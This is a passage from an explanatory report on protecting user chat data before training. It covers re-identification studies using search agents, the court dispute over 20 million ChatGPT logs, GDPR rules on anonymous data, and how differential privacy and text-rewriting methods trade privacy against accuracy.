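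Lermen and colleagues went on to the second step, finding the name. They started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 (67 per cent) correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

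These people were easier to find than most, since they had chosen to publish their identities. The agent did worse on redacted interviews that Anthropic had published. It identified nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research and apparently misidentified two others. However, Lermen and colleagues had to judge the matches by hand because they had no list of the real names.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had a language model invent interviews with 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum, using public information about each person. They removed direct identifiers and gave the interviews to 15 model set-ups, most of which could search the web. The five best set-ups named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of cases. Three models whose weights anyone can download did so in 15 to 28 per cent of cases without searching, using what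 they had learned in training.

The models often gave wrong names. When Wen and Li kept only the answers that the models had marked as high-confidence, the share of correct names rose from 18–45 per cent to 89–97 per cent for the six strongest set-ups with search. An attacker can therefore discard most of the wrong guesses without knowing the correct names.

Neither study shows how many ordinary chatbot users an attacker could name. Wen and Li also examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, using a smaller model, and verified only 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. False matches would probably be a bigger problem among ordinary users. Suppose an attacker correctly names half of the users who have a findable public profile, and gives someone else's name to 2 per cent of those who don't. If one user in a hundred has such a profile, 10,000 users' chat logs would yield 50 right names and 198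 wrong ones. The people wrongly named would be harmed in a different way, because the attacker would attach a stranger's medical history to them.

### Does better masking stop the search?

Wen and Li tried several defences on 143 interviews that at least one set-up had already identified. The figures are percentages, and the last column is an average over 12 set-ups.

| Treatment | Characters changed | Interviews identified |
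|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.1 |
| Masking by Presidio | 0.42 | 62.0 |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50 | 45.9 |
| Redacting passages that a trained model flags | 2.64 | 35.1 |
| Replacing details with false ones | 0.85 | 34.2 |

After Presidio masked the names and places, at least one set-up still identified 85.3 per cent of the interviews. The clues were mostly phrases such as a job description combined with a project and a period of years. False details worked better and prevented every attacker from identifying 44 interviews. Even so, when a false detail contradicted the others, some models treated it as a transcription error and kept the right name.

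The trained model in the table is a small one that Wen and Li trained on records of earlier attacks to spot risky passages. A client could run a similar model before uploading. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li and Li, 2026) describes another approach, AURA, which masks risky passages, has a language model write replacements, and checks candidate versions for both privacy and usefulness. Against agents with web search, AURA kept 6.4 percentage points more of the useful context than an earlier language-model anonymiser, at similar privacy. Neither study trained a model on the altered text, so how much the changes would harm training remains unknown.

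These tests need a known person to search for. Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine (2026), in *Contrastive Privacy*, propose a check that doesn't. It takes a sanitised text x′ and compares it with another text on the same subject, in both its original form y and its sanitised form y′. If x′ is closer in meaning to y than to y′, then x′ probably retains something that the sanitiser was supposed to remove. With D as the distance between two texts' embeddings, the size of the failure is:

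v = max(0, D(x′, y′) − D(x′, y))

A collection's score is its largest v over all pairs, so one bad pair is enough to fail it.

Bissias and colleagues tested whether 15 language-model sanitisers could hide which film series (the Avengers) 49 Reddit comments were about. None of them scored zero. In the worst pair for one sanitiser, it had removed "Iron Man" and "Avengers" but left "superhero movie". This is weak evidence about people, because a film series has far more associations than a private individual, and "superhero movie" fits hundreds of films. A score of zero doesn't prove safety either. In a parallel experiment with photographs, one collection scored zero although Leonardo DiCaprio's name was legible behind the blacked-out faces.

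In their second text experiment, they ran four off-the-shelf tools on 1,841 emails that mentioned a real person, Ken Lay, chairman of the energy company Enron. OpenAI's Privacy Filter left his full name in 225 emails, Presidio in 17 and Comprehend in nine. Cloud DLP removed it from all of them, but left a statement that the recipient had sold "$101 million worth of Enron stock" while urging employees to buy. Anyone who remembers the Enron scandal could guess from this that the recipient was Lay.

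### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT logs

Judges in a New York copyright case have had to decide how much protection de-identification gives. The New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of training on their articles without permission. In July 2025 they asked the court for 120 million ChatGPT logs as evidence, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with private details removed, and the publishers accepted. In October, OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample and hand over only conversations involving the publishers' work.

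In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. They relied on three safeguards: the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI keeps, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order already restricted what the parties could do with evidence. Wang also found that conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles could be relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on how people use ChatGPT in general. Stein added that users had given OpenAI their chats voluntarily.

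OpenAI objected that at least 99.99 per cent of the logs were irrelevant, and that the users had no opportunity to defend their privacy. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) argues that nobody can de-identify chats properly without removing most of their substance, because the content itself identifies people. It therefore calls it contradictory to order logs that are both "in whole" and exhaustively de-identified. Wang may have meant only that OpenAI should produce every conversation in the sample with details masked, which would not be contradictory. But the two requirements soon conflicted in practice, because the publishers needed readable conversations, and leaving more text readable may reveal more about the people who wrote it. On January 15, 2026, Wang called the extent of OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to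 redo them with a lighter touch, as Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*.

OpenAI has complied with the order. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes access controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, which *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes as anonymous. The parties still had to settle the privacy safeguards for these. In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly withholding logs and datasets (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). By early November the court had not yet ruled on fair use, the central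 question (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### When European law treats data as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Norway also applies, covers data about anyone who is identifiable, but not anonymous data. Pseudonymised data counts as personal if someone could use additional information to identify the person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that people are reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

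The EU's Court of Justice clarified whose means of identifying people count in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on September 4, 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte under code numbers and kept the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

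The court held that pseudonymised data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. The comments were personal data for Deloitte only if Deloitte could reasonably identify the writers. The Board could identify them, and its duty to name the recipients arose when it collected the comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could later identify anyone. By the same reasoning, an employer that uploads pseudonymised queries and keeps the key must tell its staff who will receive them, even if the provider can't identify anyone.

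In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person it describes. The EU's data protection authorities opposed this in February 2026, arguing that it would narrow the definition too far.

Under either wording, cheaper re-identification makes it harder for a provider to call its data anonymous, because any company can afford a $4 search. But the court said in an earlier case, *Breyer* (2016), that a method is not reasonably likely to be used if the law forbids it. A provider could argue that a contract forbidding re-identification should count in its favour too.

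### Do contracts and access limits make up the difference?

The New York judges' reasoning reflects a common reply to the research on re-identification, which is that an attack needs someone who wants to carry it out and is free to do so. The publishers' lawyers want evidence about articles, and they would risk punishment for tracing a user. Access controls can also make an attack harder, because an agent can't use a conversation to search the web if nobody can copy it out of a secured system. These controls would not stop every attack, since some of Wen and Li's models needed no search, but they would remove the method that worked best.

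This protection weakens as more people gain access, and Techdirt estimates that at least 100 lawyers could see the logs. A contract also doesn't bind a thief or prevent accidents, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents posted users' images online. It can't stop a reviewer from recognising someone unintentionally, either. If one of the pharmacist's colleagues came across the query while reviewing logs, they might know who wrote it without trying to find out.

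Such limits are harder to enforce on a training service than in a court case. The provider needs to copy the text to its training machines, may keep it for years, and often has account details that would confirm a guess about someone's identity. It can promise not to combine the text with those details, but the client can't check. The promise must also hold for as long as any copy exists, and re-identification tools keep improving. Wen and Li found that GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42 per cent of the 143 unmasked interviews when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95 per cent at its highest reasoning setting.

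## What does differential privacy promise, and against whom?

Differential privacy (DP) uses random noise to hide each record's contribution to a result, which can be a count, a table of statistics or the weights of a trained model. Its guarantee holds whatever a reader knows or later finds out. Masking, by contrast, protects the pharmacist only from readers who lack the right outside information, and a contract works only if readers keep to it. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed DP in 2006.

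### The definition

A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose M is a training run, D is the employer's file with the pharmacist's query in it, and D′ is the same file without that query. S can be any set of trained models, such as all those that complete "I'm a night-shift pharmacist in" with "Tromsø". The rule also holds when D and D′ are swapped, so including the query cannot raise or lower the probability of any outcome by much.

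Epsilon (ε), often called the privacy budget, limits the ratio between the two probabilities. Delta (δ) allows a small probability of outcomes that break this limit. If both were zero, the two probabilities would have to be equal, and the model could learn nothing from the file. Delta has to be tiny, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen query from a file of n would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) sets δ to a tenth of 1/n.

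### What ε means in odds

Suppose an observer wants to know whether the pharmacist's query was in the file, and examines the finished model for clues. Leaving δ aside, Bayes' rule gives:

odds afterwards ≤ e^ε × odds before

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. An observer who starts from even odds can therefore reach at most 7.4 to 1, or about 88 per cent confidence.

| ε | e^ε | Highest confidence from a 50% start | Highest confidence from a 1% start |
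|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

These are upper limits, and real attackers may fall far short of them. But according to Zhao and Januszewicz's paper, researchers commonly report private fine-tuning at ε = 8. At that value, the formal guarantee puts almost no limit on how well someone can detect that a query was used.

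A large ε can still protect a secret that is hard to guess. Suppose one record contains a random six-digit code. If that record were missing, an attacker would guess the code with a probability of one in a million. With the record included and ε = 8, the probability is at most 2,981 in a million plus δ, or about 0.3 per cent. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) states that ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against detecting that a record was used, but that earlier experiments found even larger values effective against reconstructing its contents.

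DP limits only the difference one record makes. If a model learns from thousands of other people that lithium causes tremor, anyone who knows that the pharmacist takes lithium can guess that their hands shake. DP permits this inference because the model would have learned the link between lithium and tremor without the pharmacist's query.

### Repeated training and the protected unit

Privacy losses add up when several procedures use the same data, a property called composition. *DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the simplest form of the rule, in which procedures with budgets ε₁, …, εₖ have a combined budget of ε₁ + … + εₖ. If the employer trains a new model every quarter on a file that includes the query, four runs at ε = 2 add up to ε = 8. An observer who starts at even odds could then reach 99.97 per cent confidence after seeing all four models, compared with 88 per cent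 after seeing one. More precise accounting gives a lower total when there are many small steps, as in training.

People can query a finished DP model, study its weights or combine it with other information without weakening the privacy guarantee, as long as they don't go back to the original data. This property is called post-processing. But developers use the original data to try out different settings before the final training run, and Zhao and colleagues note that the reported privacy budget usually leaves out these trial runs.

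The guarantee also depends on what the system's designer counts as one record, which may be one query, a fixed length of text or everything a user has contributed. If it is one query and the pharmacist has sent k of them, the guarantee for the pharmacist weakens from ε to kε. Three queries at ε = 2 give ε = 6, enough to raise an observer's confidence from 50 to 99.8 per cent. The allowance δ also grows, by a factor of up to 164 in this example.

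User-level DP avoids this by treating all of one user's queries as a single record. It protects Kari Nilsen less, because Nilsen is not the user. If five employees mention Nilsen, their queries make up five records, and the guarantee for Nilsen weakens to 5ε.

### Who adds the noise?

Randomised response satisfies the definition, although it is four decades older. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys that ask embarrassing questions. Suppose an employer asks 1,000 people whether they take psychiatric medication. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. Each answer is therefore truthful with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

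People who take medication say "yes" with probability 3/4, and people who don't say it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero. If p is the true share of people who take medication, the expected share of "yes" answers is:

λ = ¾p + ¼(1 − p) = ¼ + ½p

The employer can solve this for p, using the observed share λ̂:

p̂ = 2λ̂ − ½

If 100 of the 1,000 people take medication, about 75 of them say "yes", along with about 225 of the other 900. The 300 "yes" answers give λ̂ = 0.3 and p̂ = 0.1, which is the correct proportion. A single "yes" reveals little, because it raises the probability that the person takes medication only from 10 to 25 per cent.

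The noise makes the survey less precise. The standard error of λ̂ is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or 1.45 percentage points, and the correction doubles it to 2.9. If everyone answered truthfully, the standard error would be √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or 0.9 points. The employer would need roughly 9,300 noisy answers to match that precision.

Randomised response is an example of local DP, in which people add noise before sharing their answers. In central DP, a trusted collector receives the true answers and adds noise to the total. One person can change the number of "yes" answers by at most one, so a little noise is enough. At the same ε, this noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3 people and raises the survey's standard error only from 0.95 to 0.96 percentage points.

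*A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) presents these models as different assumptions about trust and control over raw data. The collector never learns anyone's true answer under local DP, whereas under central DP it learns all of them, and the guarantee protects people only from those who see the published total. Local DP would therefore suit a client who distrusts the provider, but a whole query is much harder to randomise than a "yes" or "no", whether the device adds the noise to the words or to their embedding.

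### How DP-SGD trains a model

Most private training uses central DP, through a method called differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced it in 2016. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples before each update. DP-SGD limits how much each example can contribute and then hides that contribution in noise:

1. The software picks a batch by including each of the n records independently with probability q. An observer can't be sure that a given record took part in a given update, which strengthens the guarantee.
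2. It calculates a separate gradient g for each record in the batch and shortens any that is longer than a limit C, using g × min(1, C/‖g‖). If C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. It sums the clipped gradients. Adding or removing one record can now change the sum by at most C.
4. It adds a random number to every coordinate of the sum, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σC. The number σ is called the noise multiplier. It then divides by the expected batch size, qn.
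5. It updates the weights with this noisy average and starts again with a new batch.
6. A program called a privacy accountant works out ε for the whole run from q, σ, the number of updates and the chosen δ. The clipping limit has no effect on ε, because the noise grows and shrinks with it.

In one of Zhao and Januszewicz's experiments, 50 training updates on 6,988 maths problems, with about 128 per batch and σ = 0.484, gave ε = 8.

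The noise can easily be larger than the signal from the data. The LoRA adapter in the earlier example has 65,536 numbers, so with C = 1 and σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical length of 0.5 × √65,536 = 128. Each clipped gradient has a length of at most 1, so 128 of them could add up to that length only if they all pointed in the same direction. DP training therefore works better with small adapters, which have fewer coordinates to add noise to, and with large batches, which add more signal to the same amount of noise.

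A reported ε is only correct if the software does what the privacy calculation assumes. Ertan and van Dijk (2026) write in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that most implementations shuffle the data and split it into equal-sized batches, because this is faster, but calculate ε as if they had sampled each record independently. Shuffling can give a weaker guarantee, so the true ε may be higher than reported.

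### The provider still reads every query

DP-SGD needs the raw text to calculate each gradient, so even a provider that runs it correctly can read the pharmacist's query. The noise it adds protects the pharmacist from people with access to the finished model, including customers who query it and anyone who steals its weights, but not from someone who steals the training file.

Zhao and colleagues' proof explicitly assumes a trusted curator who holds the data and runs the training, and they list a compromised curator as a case it doesn't cover. The proof also doesn't cover the gradients of individual records, which the curator calculates but never releases.

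*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that DP-SGD defends against an attacker who holds the model's weights, whereas a deployed model usually exposes only its answers. A client whose model stays behind an API therefore gives up accuracy for protection it may not need, unless someone steals the weights or the provider publishes them.

A client also has to trust the provider to add the noise. Attacks on the finished model can show that it leaks more than promised, but failed attacks can't show that it is safe, since a better one might succeed. The US standards agency NIST published Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) to help organisations judge claims such as a software vendor's promise that nobody will be able to re-identify the people in a database. A training service's client would at least want to know ε, δ,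 the protected unit and who holds the raw data.

Differential privacy can also limit what the provider learns if the client does the training. Sha and colleagues consider organisations, such as hospitals, that are not allowed to send their data to an outside fine-tuning service, and have them run DP-SGD on an open model on their own machines. If such a client later uploads the adapter for a provider to host, the provider receives only the output of a DP procedure, so the guarantee holds against the provider too. A client without suitable hardware or a downloadable model could ask the provider to run DP-SGD inside a trusted execution environment.

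### What the noise costs in accuracy

The clearest example of a language model trained entirely with DP is VaultGemma, which Google released in 2025. It has a billion weights and was trained on the same 13 trillion tokens of text as one of Google's ordinary Gemma 2 models. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The paper compares the model's scores, given as percentages, with those of Gemma 3, a newer Google model of the same size, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

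| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap comes from Gemma 3's newer training methods rather than from the noise.

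They also tested whether the models would reproduce their training data by giving each model the first 50 tokens of about a million passages and checking whether it produced the next 50. All the ordinary Gemma models reproduced some passages exactly or almost exactly, while VaultGemma reproduced none.

The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than all the text about a person. Sinha and colleagues count repeated sequences separately, and their sampling could include the same document up to seven times. A document included seven times would have a weaker guarantee of ε = 14. A person who features in hundreds of documents has almost no formal protection.

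Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that private training also makes models less factual. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on AI products that appeared after GPT-J's original training. They had it write articles on the same subjects and measured the share of correct claims.

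| Training | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

At ε = 8, fine-tuning on the AI articles produced no measurable improvement. The differences are small, and the one between ε = 16 and ordinary fine-tuning on the same articles could be due to chance. However, human reviewers also found more unsupported claims with DP.

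Some of this loss is unavoidable, since DP limits what a model can learn from any one record. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before the private models picked it up. A model trained on the employer's file could learn that lithium causes tremor if many people had asked about it, but not a rare side effect that came up once. More worryingly, the private models wrote false claims in place of the facts they had failed to learn. The noise had spread probability over more of the possible next words.

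### Why a bigger model doesn't solve the problem

Developers can usually improve ordinary models by using more computing power. McKenna and colleagues studied whether this works with differential privacy by training BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words. The models had between 4 million and 778 million weights. The researchers measured the error at 18 levels of noise and predicted from the results how best to use a given amount of computation.

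For the same amount of computation, the best model trained with differential privacy is typically at least ten times smaller than the best one trained without it. With 10²² calculations, the predicted optimum is about 100 million weights with differential privacy and 10 billion without it. Private training has to use much of its computation on large batches, which reduce the effect of the noise, so less is left for a large model.

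Beyond a certain point, extra computation hardly improves a model. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, that point is about 10²⁰ calculations and a model of 114 million weights. To improve the model further, a developer needs more people's data or a weaker privacy guarantee. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-weight model optimally could require data from a billion people, with ε at about 10.

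These predictions are for training a model from scratch, and McKenna and colleagues leave fine-tuning to later work. Fine-tuning should need less data, because the model has already learned the language and only has to learn the task. But a client with a few thousand queries can't average out the noise over batches as large as those Google used for VaultGemma, which held about 518,000 sequences each.

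### Protecting a whole user

Protecting everything a user has written takes more noise than protecting one example. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) describes two ways that Google researchers tried to reduce this noise. Both first limit how many examples each user can contribute. One then samples individual examples and adds enough noise to protect all of a user's examples, while the other samples users and uses all their remaining examples.

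A high limit on each user's contributions requires more noise to hide the most active users, while a low limit discards much of their data. When sampling examples, the researchers got good results by setting the limit at the median number of examples per user. They also proved that this method needs far less noise than earlier calculations had suggested.

They tested both methods by fine-tuning a model with 350 million weights on news articles and on posts from Stack Overflow, a programming forum. Sampling users usually worked better, and both methods gave better results than the model without fine-tuning. For the employer, this means user-level protection is feasible, but training would discard most queries from a pharmacist who sends hundreds.

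### Time and memory

Ordinary training can add up the gradients of a batch as it computes them, but DP-SGD has to measure and clip each example's gradient separately. For a model with 13 billion weights, one gradient takes 26 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing the gradients for a batch of 128 examples would take more than three terabytes. Some software stores them anyway, and some saves memory by calculating each gradient twice.

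*FlashDP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids both by calculating gradients, clipping them and adding noise in a single operation on the graphics card. It trained Llama-13B on four A100 cards at 90 per cent of the speed of ordinary training, without using more memory. It clips each layer's gradient separately rather than the gradient as a whole. With software like this, the slowdown from DP is minor compared with the loss of accuracy.

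### A lower limit on the noise

In January 2026, Ertan and van Dijk proved that DP-SGD can't give strong privacy with very little noise. They consider a single pass through shuffled data, in M updates. Their attacker sees every noisy update and knows the gradients of all the other records, and the target's gradient is as long as clipping allows. Under these assumptions, strong privacy requires:

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

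For 390 updates, the noise limit is 0.29. Below that, an attacker who starts from even odds can correctly tell at least 72 per cent of the time whether the target's record was used. The limit falls slowly with longer training, to 0.17 after 23 million updates. A similar result holds when the software samples records independently.

Ertan and van Dijk then trained models with noise exactly at the limit. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the noise reduced accuracy after ten passes from 80.1 to 40.4 per cent. On AG News, a test of sorting news stories by topic, it reduced accuracy after 25 passes from 91.4 to 82.6 per cent. Even this much noise gave little formal privacy. On CIFAR-10, ε was at least 19.5 after one pass and above 100 after ten.

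The result doesn't rule out useful private training. VaultGemma's noise multiplier was 0.61 and Zhao and colleagues used about 0.5, both above the limit. The proof also assumes an attacker who sees every update. In a cloud service, normally only the provider does, and it can read the queries anyway. Customers see only the finished model, so they can probably learn less than the official ε allows, though it's hard to prove how much less.

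### Learning from ratings and rewards

To train on users' ratings, providers usually build a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer, then adjust the chatbot to score well on it. Many private versions of this method protect only the rating, by flipping it at random (randomised response). *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) argues that protecting only the rating suits paid reviewers but not users, whose prompts may be more sensitive than their ratings. Its example is a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks about treatment for Parkinson's disease.

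Cho and Sun protect the prompt, both candidate answers and the rating together. They add noise only while training the reward model, and the provider still sees the conversations. An existing chatbot then writes several answers and the reward model picks the best. This step is post-processing, so it uses no more of the privacy budget. On a public set of human preferences, the method worked better than earlier DP methods at every ε they tried.

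Another kind of training replaces human ratings with automatic checks. The model tries several answers to each problem, and a program rewards those that match a reference answer. In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues published what they believe is the first DP guarantee for this kind of training. This was difficult because the answers to a problem all depend on that problem, and the method scores them relative to each other. If each answer's gradient were clipped separately, removing one problem with eight answers could change the sum of the gradients by as much as 8C. Zhao and colleagues instead combine the eight gradients into one and clip that, which limits the change to C.

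The test used ε = 8 and a model with 1.5 billion weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the gains in percentage points.

| Test | Before training | After private training | Private gain | Gain without DP | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 49.1 | 51.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 85% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 70.7 | 74.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 90% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 66.7 | 71.5 | 4.7 | 10.5 | 45% |

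The maths results look good partly because there was little to gain even without DP. About half of the improvement on MATH came from putting answers in the required format. On CommonsenseQA, where the model had more to learn, DP removed more than half of the gain. Zhao and colleagues suspect that noise makes each update less effective, which matters more when the model has more to learn.

The privacy guarantee covers a single problem rather than a person. The method also works only where a program can check the answer. It could train a model to calculate doses, but not to decide whether the pharmacist should tell Kari Nilsen about the tremor, because no program can check that decision.

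### What the model had memorised before

When a client fine-tunes an existing model with DP, the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Sinha and colleagues warn that the model may already have memorised personal details from its original training, and that private fine-tuning doesn't erase them.

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* that further training can even make those details easier to extract. They chose 200 email addresses of Enron employees from the company's published emails, leaving out any that followed an obvious pattern such as first name and surname. They then used reinforcement learning to train three models on 1,052 questions about facts such as a person's date of birth. The questions included no email addresses.

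Before this training, DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the three models, produced 31 of the 200 addresses when given the employees' names, and afterwards it produced 74. The smallest, Qwen3-8B, went from one to ten. The models never produced the invented addresses that the researchers included as a check, so they weren't just guessing more freely. DeepSeek refused requests as often as before, so a routine safety test might not have revealed the change.

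The study covers only one company's email addresses, and other kinds of personal data may behave differently. It doesn't test DP either, but by DP's definition, DP-SGD would have protected only the 1,052 questions here, not the email addresses. To protect the addresses, the developer would have had to use DP in the original training, as Google did with VaultGemma.

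## What happens if noise is added before the query leaves the device?

Under local differential privacy, the pharmacist's device adds the noise, so the provider receives only an altered query. The device can alter the query's words, letters or embedding.

Whole queries are hard to randomise because they could be any text. Under plain local differential privacy, the device must be nearly as likely to send the same output if the pharmacist had typed a recipe instead. A model can't learn much about tremor from an upload that meets this condition.

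### Metric differential privacy

In 2013 Konstantinos Chatzikokolakis and colleagues proposed a looser rule, now often called metric DP. For any two inputs x and x′ and any output y:

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) = y]

Here d is the distance between the inputs, usually measured between their embeddings. If two texts mean nearly the same thing, the provider can hardly tell which one the client wrote. The protection weakens as the texts get further apart in meaning.

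Epsilon is now a rate per unit of distance, so its value means little without the unit. Using a unit one tenth the size would make ε ten times smaller without changing the noise.

### Replacing "lithium"

One way to apply metric DP to words is the exponential mechanism, which draws a random replacement and favours words close to the original. If the true word is w, the device picks candidate v with a probability proportional to:

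e^(−ε × d(w, v) / 2)

The formula divides by 2 because changing the true word can change both the candidate's weight and the sum of all the weights. Each can change by a factor of up to e^(ε × d / 2), so together they can change the candidate's probability by up to e^(ε × d), the factor in the definition.

This table applies the formula to "lithium", with invented distances and only five candidates.

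| Word sent | Distance from "lithium" | Probability at ε = 2 | Probability at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lithium | 0 | 39.1% | 90.6% |
| valproate (also for bipolar disorder) | 0.5 | 23.7% | 7.4% |
| sertraline (an antidepressant) | 0.8 | 17.6% | 1.7% |
| ibuprofen (a painkiller) | 1.2 | 11.8% | 0.2% |
| coffee | 1.6 | 7.9% | 0.03% |

At ε = 2, the received word can shift the provider's odds between "lithium" and "valproate" by a factor of at most 2.7, and between "lithium" and "coffee" by at most 25. The provider therefore learns more about whether the original word was a drug than about which drug it was. That may not help the pharmacist, since the most likely substitute suggests the same diagnosis. The noise also harms training, because if the device sends "ibuprofen", the model trains on an example in which a painkiller makes someone's hands shake.

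The choice is harder with a real vocabulary. Adding 50,000 words as distant as "coffee" would reduce the chance of keeping "lithium" at ε = 10 from 91 to about 6 per cent, because one of them would probably be chosen even though each is very unlikely. Most words in the query would turn into unrelated ones. Designers often respond by raising ε into the hundreds.

### Why a budget per word misleads

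Privacy losses add up across the words of a text, as they do across training runs. If each word of a 20-word query has ε = 10, the total budget is 200. Under plain DP, the upload could then shift the odds between two possible queries by a factor of up to e²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁸⁶, so the guarantee provides almost no protection.

To keep the total at 2, the device would have to give each word ε = 0.1. With the five candidates above, it would then keep "lithium" 20.8 per cent of the time, barely more than if it picked one of the five at random.

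Metric DP softens this a little, because the exponent depends on the distances between corresponding words. Two queries that differ only in "lithium" and "valproate" stay fairly hard to tell apart, but queries on different subjects differ in nearly every word, so the distances add up and the provider can easily tell which subject a query is about.

### How much rewritten text leaks in practice

These totals are worst cases, and a rewritten text may leak far less. To find out how much, Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, tested six rewriting mechanisms on flight enquiries, film reviews, voice-assistant commands and customer reviews. In each trial, a mechanism rewrote a sentence, and a language model acting as the attacker had to say which of two candidates was the original. If the attacker is right with probability p, the measured privacy loss is:

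ε measured = ln(p / (1 − p))

Guessing at random gives a value of zero, and guessing correctly 90 per cent of the time gives 2.2. The researchers ran 10,000 trials per setting and used a cautious estimate of p, so the highest value they could record was 7.54.

Methods with the same stated ε had very different measured losses. ADePT and DP-BART add noise to the embedding of a whole sentence and then generate a new sentence from it. Their measured loss stayed close to zero, even with a stated ε of 1,000 or more. DP-Prompt and DP-MLM choose each token at random, and their loss was much higher and rose with ε. At ε = 1,000, DP-Prompt returned one customer review almost word for word, including the writer's request not to share their name, while ADePT turned the same review into unrelated words. At ε = 10, DP-Prompt's version was also gibberish.

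Part of the gap exists because some designers state ε per sentence and others state it per token. But the ranking stayed the same when the researchers converted all the ε values to sentence totals for the flight enquiries.

They also trained classifiers on the rewritten text and tested them on unaltered text, which is close to what a training service's client would do. Classifiers trained on text from ADePT and DP-BART, which leaked least, were the least accurate. Token-by-token rewriting produced more accurate classifiers but made it easier to infer a reviewer's gender.

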